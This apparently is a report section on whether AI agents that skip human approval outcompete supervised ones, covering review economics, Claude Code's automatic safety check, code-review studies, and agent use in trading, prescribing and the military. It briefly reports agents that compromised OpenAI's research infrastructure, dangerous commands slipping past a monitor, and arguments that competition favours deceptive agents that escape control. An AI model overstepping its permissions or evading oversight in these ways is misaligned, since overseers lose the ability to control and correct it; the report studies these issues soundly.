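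## Whether systems without human approval outcompete supervised ones

Hammond and colleagues predict a competitive advantage for autonomous, adaptive agents. Autonomy could contribute to this advantage by letting agents work faster, at lower cost, at larger scale and around the clock, and adaptivity could add to it by letting them learn while in use.

An agent that never asks for approval avoids the delays and limits of human review. Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes for a job and has to ask for approval three times. If the person takes 20 minutes to answer each time, the job takes 100 minutes. A request sent at eleven at night may go unanswered until morning. The person's time also costs money, and someone who spends two minutes on each request can handle at most 240 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running.

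An agent that needs human approval can still learn, and the approval may even help. When a person rejects a hotel booking and explains why, the agent can store the reason for future bookings. An unsupervised agent may never find out that the hotel was a bad choice.

### When a review is worth its cost

A firm that uses agents gains from having a person approve an action if

error rate × loss avoided > cost of review

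A firm must decide whether to check each action its agents take, much as the driver decides how long to check her new policy. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each action, so a review costs $2. The agent gets 1 per cent of actions wrong, each mistake costs $500, and the reviewer catches them all. Each review then prevents $5 in losses on average, so the firm should keep reviewing. A rival that stops reviewing saves $2 per action but loses $5 to mistakes, so in the long run the careful firm can charge less.

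Now suppose the firm bears only 30 per cent of the loss, because its terms of service or the difficulty of suing it leave the rest to others. A review is now worth $1.50 to the firm and still costs $2. The firm drops it and gains 50 cents per action, while everyone else loses $3.50. A rival that keeps reviewing out of conscience has to charge more or earn less. With these numbers, review survives only if the firm bears more than 40 per cent of the loss.

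A firm that bears the whole loss can still drop a useful review if it notices only three in ten of its agent's errors, because the review will again seem to save just $1.50. Dropping the review lowers the firm's own profits, so competition may eventually correct the mistake, but only if someone traces the losses to the missing review.

Rare disasters create a similar problem. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million also averages $5 per action. But a firm with $1 million in assets can pay only a fifth of such a loss, so the review is worth only $1 per action to the firm's owners. Economists call such a firm judgement-proof.

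Competition therefore removes useful oversight mainly where outsiders bear the losses from an agent's mistakes or the losses go unnoticed. It mostly removes reviews that cost more than they save when the firm sees its agent's mistakes and bears the losses itself.

An agent can easily shift burdens onto a stranger, as a small case from India shows. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, a personal assistant on WhatsApp, to book a courier. According to Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, the courier soon begged Sanjeed to stop the AI's calls, which were coming every minute and keeping the courier from his work. Sanjeed also had problems, including bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund. But requiring Faff to ask him before calling again would have taken up his time and mainly helped the courier.

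### How much reviewers catch

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that reviewers miss most mistakes when requests are frequent and mostly routine. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and small-team subscribers so that the agent no longer asks them to approve each action. An automatic check now blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

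Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

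At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the review that was worth $5 is worth 68 cents. The automatic check would be worth $4.45. Adding a human reviewer after it would add only about 3 cents per action, because people stopped just six of the 1,053 commands that the check had let through.

A tester who clicks "approve" without thinking might spend five seconds on it instead of two minutes, which costs 8 cents at $60 an hour. Even a careless glance would be worth that if 1 per cent of actions led to a $500 mistake. But most of these requests concern routine commands. If one command in 10,000 led to such a mistake, the expected loss would be 5 cents per command, so even a reviewer who caught every mistake would cost more than they saved.

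Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code and wants it to run for longer without interruption. The testers worked on somebody else's code and had nothing at stake. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

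People pay more attention when an agent asks them something more interesting. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting a job. Some of those users must be changing their minds rather than catching errors. Even so, a person who reads one plan probably supervises an agent better, and in much less time, than a person who clicks through fifty commands.

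Users also change their habits as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

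Anthropic's researchers think experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and noted that these users don't intervene much more often than newer users. Over 20 turns, they interrupt about twice instead of once. People who were unhappy with the agent had also probably left long before their 750th session. Stepping in works much better for code, which programmers can usually restore to an earlier version, than for an email or a payment.

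The same research looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in the most complex. Claude made these classifications and couldn't see reviews that happened later. The drop is still plausible, because approving each step takes longer when there are more steps. People are therefore most likely to stop doing it on long jobs, where there are also more chances for something to go wrong.

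### When output outruns the reviewers

Programmers normally submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reads before anyone merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a public target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

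The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By the researchers' more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for an increase of about 46 per cent. The new pull requests were larger than before, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. Few of the extra pull requests came from longer hours.

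Reviewers couldn't keep up, because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Much of the remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

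This looks like the premise coming true inside one company. Human review became scarce there without anyone having to decide it was useless. The target counted merged pull requests, so managers could see the extra output but not the lost review.

The value of the lost reviews is harder to judge. The company reversed merged changes no more often than before, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But neither measure captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. If such problems are building up, they will hurt the company, but perhaps too late for it to trace them to the skipped reviews.

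The study is less useful on adaptivity. Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The later gain could reflect learning by the agents, but the developers may have been learning instead, and better models also came out during those months. Nobody compared an agent that remembered its past work with one that didn't.

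Anthropic reports that teams using its automatic check ship about 25 per cent more pull requests than others. This is the kind of advantage Hammond and colleagues had in mind, but the difference may arise because keen users switched first. Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The study contrasts this approach, which treats human review as the bottleneck, with the view that people must stay accountable at every step. It also warns that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and skipped checks. A company that requires human review may therefore get less of it than its rules suggest.

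Some of the delay comes from poor timing, which better software could reduce. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several agents, each missing some detail. One agent building a sales report might need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another might need to know whether shoppers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't need the answer. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

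Searching becomes less promising with every failure. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and a is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

pa(1 − a)^k ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − a)^k]

With p at 60 per cent and a at 50 per cent, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, the second 21 per cent and the third 14 per cent, so at some point the agent should ask instead of searching again. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because it loses no time while it waits. But every question also delays other agents' questions, so no rule that ranks questions one agent at a time gives the best result.

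In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for these delays cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. So some of the disadvantage of supervised systems comes from asking at the wrong moment. However, the model favours human input by assuming that the person's answers are always right. It also covers requests for information rather than permission, and an agent waiting for permission to pay a bill may have nothing else to do.

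Companies can also save staff time by having agents refer fewer cases to people. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can adjust when its customer-service agents pass a case to a person if staff are short. How much supervision a customer's case gets may therefore depend on how many staff are available.

### Where agents still need people

OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents anywhere, but they still have to help the agents. By August 2026, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

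These people were steering the work towards a result they wanted, not just giving formal approval, so they had good reason to do it well. The figure doesn't show that the tasks would have failed without them, since a researcher may step in to save time. But it suggests that an agent with occasional human help can finish long jobs that it might not finish alone. Such a team still gets most of the benefits of autonomy, because the agent may work for hours between interventions.

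Some start-ups that make personal agents keep people involved for a more commercial reason, which is that their software can't complete every task reliably. Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo pass the tasks it can't handle to human workers, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which cites a CNBC report. Wajo has people make phone calls and solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. Marissa Mayer, who runs Dazzle, described a customer who wanted a roof replaced, a window repaired and a glass table top. The AI confused the kinds of glass and was working out whether the table top would fit the window when a human worker noticed the mistake.

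Wajo's chief executive says people will stop using agents that can't get things done. If she is right, a start-up that removed its human workers to save money would lose customers to one that kept them. But keeping human workers reduces privacy, because a customer who thinks she is writing to a machine may mention things she would never tell a stranger.

Surveys of companies are less detailed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive. The share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was essentially unchanged from a year earlier (37 per cent in both years, according to ITPro). Meanwhile, the share who reported scaling up agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27 to 40 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues.

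If agents gave firms a large advantage, more firms should be reporting higher profits by now. But competition may have passed the gains on to customers, or the firms may have started using agents too recently. McKinsey's results also don't show how closely anyone supervised the agents. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that the firms getting the most from AI more often build human validation into their processes. This is some evidence against the view that firms get ahead by removing people from the process, though successful firms may just be better at everything, including supervision.

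### The selection argument

Supervision could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Hammond and colleagues describe selection pressures, the forces that determine which traits of a system persist. Training is the most obvious one for AI, but developers, buyers and regulators also select when they copy some systems and abandon or ban others. Hammond and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, who made a similar evolutionary argument in 2023, on the danger that competition will favour aggressive or deceptive agents.

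Applied to human approval, the argument has three steps.

1. Agents differ in how often they stop for a person.
2. Agents that stop less often do better by the standards people use to choose agents.
3. People keep and copy the agents that do better, and drop the others.

If all three conditions hold, agents that rarely stop for approval will become normal. The first clearly holds. Muse asks before a purchase, while a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The second depends on what people measure. A company that counts merged pull requests will favour agents that don't wait for reviewers, but one that also counts the cost of later repairs might not.

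The third step can be slow, or fail, if people leave agents that make serious mistakes. Suppose one user in ten has an unsupervised agent and the rest have a supervised one. If the unsupervised group grows 25 per cent each quarter relative to the supervised group, it will be the majority after ten quarters. But if a fifth of its members also leave each quarter after a serious mistake, the growth factor is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and its share stays at one in ten. If half of those people never notice the mistake and so stay, the factor is 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125, and the unsupervised group becomes the majority in just under five years.

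Buyers seem to care about reliability. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* lists worries about security and reliability among the obstacles to wider use of personal agents. It also reports Instinct's claim that about half of those who sign up still use the agent weekly after the first month. The other half were free to leave, though their reasons may have had nothing to do with reliability. But buyers can't reject an agent for faults they don't see, such as the slightly worse prices that the weaker model got in Anthropic's office market.

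The outcome also depends on which agents are available. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which copies of an AI model played a game that rewarded cooperation but gave each player an incentive to be selfish. Successful strategies passed to the next generation. Copies of Claude kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4's rate started at about 70 per cent and fell, and Gemini's was often below 60. The models date from 2024, so the ranking means little now, but the same selection process led to quite different behaviour across models.

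Law can change what firms and buyers select for. In the earlier example, the firm dropped a useful review because it bore only 30 per cent of the loss. A liability rule that raised its share to 50 per cent would make the review worth $2.50 to the firm, more than it costs, so the firm would bring it back without being ordered to. It could also replace the reviewer with an automatic check that caught more. A rule requiring a human click for every action would not give firms this reason to care about the result, and Anthropic's evidence suggests they could comply with reviewers who miss most of what matters.

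Rules that cover only some systems may also shift work to the systems they don't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted internal use of its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI expects computing power to shift to other uses whenever new controls take effect. Requiring approval for only the most capable agents might similarly shift work to agents that don't need it.

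### The case against fully autonomous agents

Whether autonomous agents win in the market is separate from whether anyone should build them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They divide AI systems into five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In the middle, the model chooses which tools to use and with what inputs. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond any preset limits. They call only this level fully autonomous.

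One of their arguments is that mistakes build on one another. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete 20 steps without an error 82 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent. A person who checks the work halfway through can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest. Their more serious worry is that an agent free to write and run any code could override the controls people put on it. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

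The paper reviews products, surveys and earlier research, but doesn't measure how much the risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next. It also acknowledges that agents become more helpful as they gain autonomy. An agent that helps a blind person through a busy station, for example, would be of little use if it needed approval for every step.

In its research on experienced users, Anthropic indirectly replies that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving each action. This is closer to Mitchell and colleagues' position than it looks. Claude Code writes and runs code within limits that its automatic check enforces, so they would presumably call it semi-autonomous as long as those limits hold.

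These safeguards don't always hold, so an agent designed to be semi-autonomous can have more freedom than its makers intended. In Anthropic's own test, the automatic check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then brought the system back with much tighter restrictions and paused some training for two weeks.

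OpenAI accepted a delay while competing with other companies, but it had a strong reason to, since the agents had damaged its own systems. A company whose agents harm only outsiders would have less reason to stop.

Mitchell and colleagues don't deny that full autonomy might give companies an advantage. If the advantage were large, a company that refused to build fully autonomous agents would lose ground to those that did, and only a rule binding all of them would help. If agents can provide most of that advantage while working for hours within firm limits and submitting their plans and irreversible steps to people for approval, a company that refuses full autonomy loses much less. The evidence from programming favours the second possibility, but code changes are usually easier to undo than payments.

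## Delegation in finance, medicine and the military

A task is high-stakes if mistakes can cause large losses that are hard to reverse and can fall on people who did not choose the agent. A patient cannot undo taking the wrong drug the way a programmer can usually undo a bad change to code. A missile strike on the wrong building meets all three conditions. Buying car insurance meets them only weakly, because the wrong policy may cost the driver a few hundred dollars, she can often switch to another, and strangers suffer only if she crashes without proper cover.

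High-stakes fields also contain many low-stakes tasks. In medicine, for example, prescribing an acne cream carries less risk than setting a dose of chemotherapy. Hammond and colleagues predict that adoption will continue in high-stakes areas, so it matters which tasks people in those areas delegate and who bears the consequences when an agent makes a mistake.

### Agents that trade

For decades, trading firms have let software place orders without human approval. A typical program does one narrow job, such as selling a large block of shares in small pieces over a day. It follows rules or a statistical model that its owner has tested on past prices, and it can react in a tiny fraction of a second. An agent built on a language model is much slower because the model has to read and write text before the agent acts. The agent may also carry out the same instruction differently on different days.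 But it can do a much wider range of tasks, and its user doesn't need to know how to program.

The older programs can also fail badly. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Knight bore the loss itself and nearly went out of business, so it had strong reason to be careful and still missed the fault.

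The broker Robinhood brought language-model agents to ordinary American investors in 2026. In May it let customers connect an agent of their own, such as Claude, to its trading platform. According to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, the agent could trade only shares, and only with money the customer had moved into a separate account. Setting this up took some technical skill. At the end of September, Robinhood began offering ready-made agents to all its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

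A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford shares. The customer can also set up a "Loop", which might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities all night. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and make it ask for approval before each trade, but they don't have to.

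Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through the earlier, technical version, and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is an average of about 200 transactions a day per account. Approving them at two minutes each would take more than six and a half hours a day, so people can hardly be checking most of them. But a few very busy accounts may make up much of the total, and the company's count may include more than completed trades.

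Robinhood's figures show that agents trade a lot, but they don't show that their users profit. Suppose a customer gives an agent $1,000, the agent trades the whole sum 200 times a day, and each trade costs 0.02 per cent because of the gap between buying and selling prices. The customer would lose nearly $40 on the first day unless the agent's choices earned it back.

Robinhood's executives argue that agents give ordinary people tools comparable to Wall Street's. But beating the market is a positional gain, since one investor can do better than average only if others do worse. An agent that checks prices every morning cannot trade as fast as a professional firm's algorithms. Someone who keeps their savings in a fund that tracks the whole market can earn roughly the market's return without an agent. Brokers face stronger pressure than investors do. Robinhood wants to attract active traders,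 and eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect their own agents. Roberts thinks they will probably offer ready-made ones soon.

Customers bear most of the risk. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that users are responsible for every trade, even one the agent makes without asking. Robinhood's risk disclosure warns that agents' strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The company holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent is in much the same position as one who asks a friend. This comparison seems weak, because a friend doesn't usually place the order. Roberts considers the legal position unclear.

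The separate account limits a customer's losses, so someone who deposits $1,000 to buy shares can lose at most $1,000. But Robinhood plans to add futures, which can cost a trader more than the original deposit. Other people would be at risk mainly if many agents bought or sold the same thing at once.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, named AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 supervisory report. It warned that they might act without approval or go beyond what the user intended. It recommended that brokers track what agents do and decide where the agents need human oversight.

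### Agents that can only look

Anthropic chose a much more limited product. On 5 November 2026 it began testing Personal Finance, which lets American subscribers connect their bank and card accounts to Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Updates* (2026), it can sort a month's spending into groups, list the payments still due before payday, and point out charges that appear twice. It has read-only access, so it cannot move, manage or invest money. If Claude finds a forgotten subscription, the user has to cancel it some other way.

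This prevents the worst mistakes, such as Claude sending a user's money to a fraudster. Claude might still tell a user that she has $400 left before payday when she has $200, and she might then overspend. Anthropic tells users to check important figures with their bank.

The limit applies to the product, not the underlying model. Claude Opus 4.8 is one of the models Robinhood's customers can choose for trading. Claude can therefore buy shares through Robinhood, a licensed broker, but not through Anthropic's own finance service. Licensing probably explains part of the difference, since investment advice is regulated in the United States and Anthropic says its finance service isn't meant to give it. According to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*, Anthropic is exploring how Claude could work alongside licensed professionals and regulated firms.

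Anthropic also had little to lose by holding back, because its closest rival, OpenAI, had released a similar feature in May that couldn't make transactions either.

Brokers under the same regulator have made opposite choices about personal agents. Charles Schwab blocks those that can complete financial tasks on their own and offers customers its own AI assistant instead, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance*. Schwab may be protecting customers' money, its relationship with them, or both. American rules currently give brokers a lot of discretion over how much an agent may do.

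### Prescriptions in Utah

American law normally reserves prescribing for doctors and a few other licensed professionals. Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials agree not to enforce certain rules against a company testing an AI service. Around the beginning of 2026, the state used it to let the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI.

A patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her health and any side effects, and the system checks that she has a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the programme covered 190 common drugs at launch, but no painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections, and patients paid $4 per renewal. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class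 of drug, after which the AI would handle that class alone.

Doctors were still reviewing every AI prescription renewal in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a doctor still had to approve each one in October. Full automation therefore came later than planned, if it came at all, although news reports often described the AI as renewing prescriptions without human oversight.

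Utah has published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. They imply the following for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a lab result |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

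If the renewals had not needed a doctor's approval, about 65 in every 1,000 would have gone out even though a doctor wanted more information first. Most of these would probably have done no harm, since the patients were already taking the drugs. But a doctor who asks for a blood test sometimes finds a problem, and the data don't show how often.

The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't easily spot a symptom it had failed to ask about. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug is causing it. The 91 per cent agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how often the AI was right. Doctronic claimed at launch that its system matched doctors' treatment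 plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but those cases came from urgent care, so the figure is even weaker evidence about renewals.

The $4 fee gives the company a strong reason to end the reviews. If a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends two minutes on a renewal, the review uses up the entire fee. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do now, which would be impossible if they had to approve every routine step.

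Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, finds the company's contract with Utah unclear about who is accountable if an error injures a patient.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and in the spring 11 of its members asked the state to halt it. The state carried on but dropped two drugs from the list. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical technology nationally, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

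### A new prescription written by AI

Utah gave another start-up, Nolla Health, permission to go further. Since 5 October 2026, adults in the state with mild or moderate acne have been able to scan their faces with its app, which picks a treatment from eight creams and gels and writes a first prescription.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how doctors will gradually reduce their supervision of an AI app that prescribes acne treatment. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must check every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI prescribes without waiting for a doctor, who reviews its prescriptions weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of its prescriptions each month.

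Utah has authorised an AI system to prescribe without a clinician's prior approval, although it is unclear whether Nolla had got beyond its first 100 patients by early December. The later checks would do more to help doctors find a pattern of errors than to protect any one patient. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would include one of the ten on average, with about a 35 per cent chance of including none.

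That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can stop using the cream, and nobody else bears the consequences. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs that can cause lasting damage. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

Two other companies received permission for pilots in October. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that licensed prescribers will review August AI's refills before patients receive them at first, and afterwards in later phases. HealthDay says both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

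These companies compete mainly on price and convenience. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. A patient who gets a prescription this way doesn't disadvantage patients who see a doctor, so her gain is productive and puts no pressure on others. States may face more pressure than patients do. Utah wants to support entrepreneurs, Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in several states. If a state insists on strict terms, companies may run their pilots elsewhere.

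### Hospitals, insurers and medical bills

Billing is closer to an arms race, because every extra dollar a hospital charges comes from an insurer or a patient. Many doctors now use an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a visit and writes the medical notes. Doctors say it reduces paperwork and burnout. Straight Arrow News reports that insurers and regulators worry it may also inflate bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care.

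An insurer could respond with software that looks for reasons to cut claims. Suppose a hospital's software adds $50 to a typical $1,000 bill, and the insurer's software takes the $50 off. Each system costs $5 per claim. The bill is back at $1,000, and the two sides have spent $10 on software. If only one side stopped, it would lose $50 to save $5. The patient chose neither system but could face a delay or a refused claim.

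There is little evidence of such a contest, however. Insurers' worries don't establish that scribes inflate bills, and some of the extra diagnoses may be real ones that a busy doctor would have forgotten to record. Scribes also have little autonomy, since they draft notes and don't decide on treatment or payment. They may start an arms race over claims, but they are not yet an example of hospitals and insurers delegating that contest to agents.

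### The argument from speed in war

The military case for autonomy is that a side waiting for human approval will lose to one that doesn't wait. Suppose 20 drones attack a ship, which detects them 60 seconds before they arrive, and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only six shots, so at least 14 drones get through. A system that took one second per drone could fire at all of them.

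But she doesn't have to approve each shot. If she spends 10 seconds deciding that the attack is real and then switches the system to automatic, it has 50 seconds left to fire its 20 shots. Navies have had defensive guns with an automatic mode for decades. A person still decides whether to fight, while the machine selects the targets and times the shots.

The argument is weaker for a planned attack on a fixed target, such as a building. Suppose analysts take two hours to find and check a target, and a commander takes five minutes to approve the strike. If AI cuts the analysis to 10 minutes, the whole process falls from 125 minutes to 15. Removing the commander would save only another five. Most of the gain comes from decision support, in which AI supplies information or recommendations and a person decides, rather than from autonomous engagement, in which the system selects and attacks a target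 itself. But the commander's approval now takes up a third of the total time, so people are more likely to see it as the next delay to remove.

Speed can also turn an error into a battle. If a system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires, the other side's system may fire back within seconds, and the first system then detects a real attack. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices move wildly, but two hostile armies have no higher authority that could stop them. Firing faster helps a side only if it usually identifies its targets correctly.

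### American policy on autonomous weapons

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, a new chapter envisions a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and progress by adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

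The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is about present systems, so it is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, which is about future ones. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

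Existing policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, because it doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

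The doctrine's other main addition concerns harm to civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a primary school in Minab, Iran. The school stood beside a naval base. NDTV doesn't link the strike to AI. Several targeting experts hope AI could help prevent such deaths. For example, software could serve as an added check by comparing a proposed target with public maps and alerting a person to anything odd.

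Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also pushed to get new systems into use faster. On 28 September he signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo speeds up human approval of the equipment but doesn't change the rules on when troops may use it.

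In early October, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its stated aim is to address a purchasing system that doesn't keep pace with technology (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons while saying that people still decide whether to strike.

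### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic supplied its AI, Claude, to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used it in operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

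When talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and blocked a government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation by two votes to one.

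According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic had trained its restrictions into Claude, which had already refused some tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law behind the designation to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its products.

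The majority's concern is legitimate, because people can die if a defensive weapon fails to fire. Anthropic was concerned that a weapon could fire at the wrong target, which can also kill people. The court was deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not which of these failures was more likely.

The dispute nevertheless shows how competitive pressure can affect a company that wants to keep people in charge. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Any supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms can compete for the military contracts Anthropic has lost. This pressure came from a customer's demands and doesn't show that weapons perform better in battle without human approval.

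### Why the three fields differ

| Field | Who competes | Who mainly pays for errors | What still required a person in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Brokers for customers, investors for returns | The customer | Funding the agent's account, but not approving each trade |
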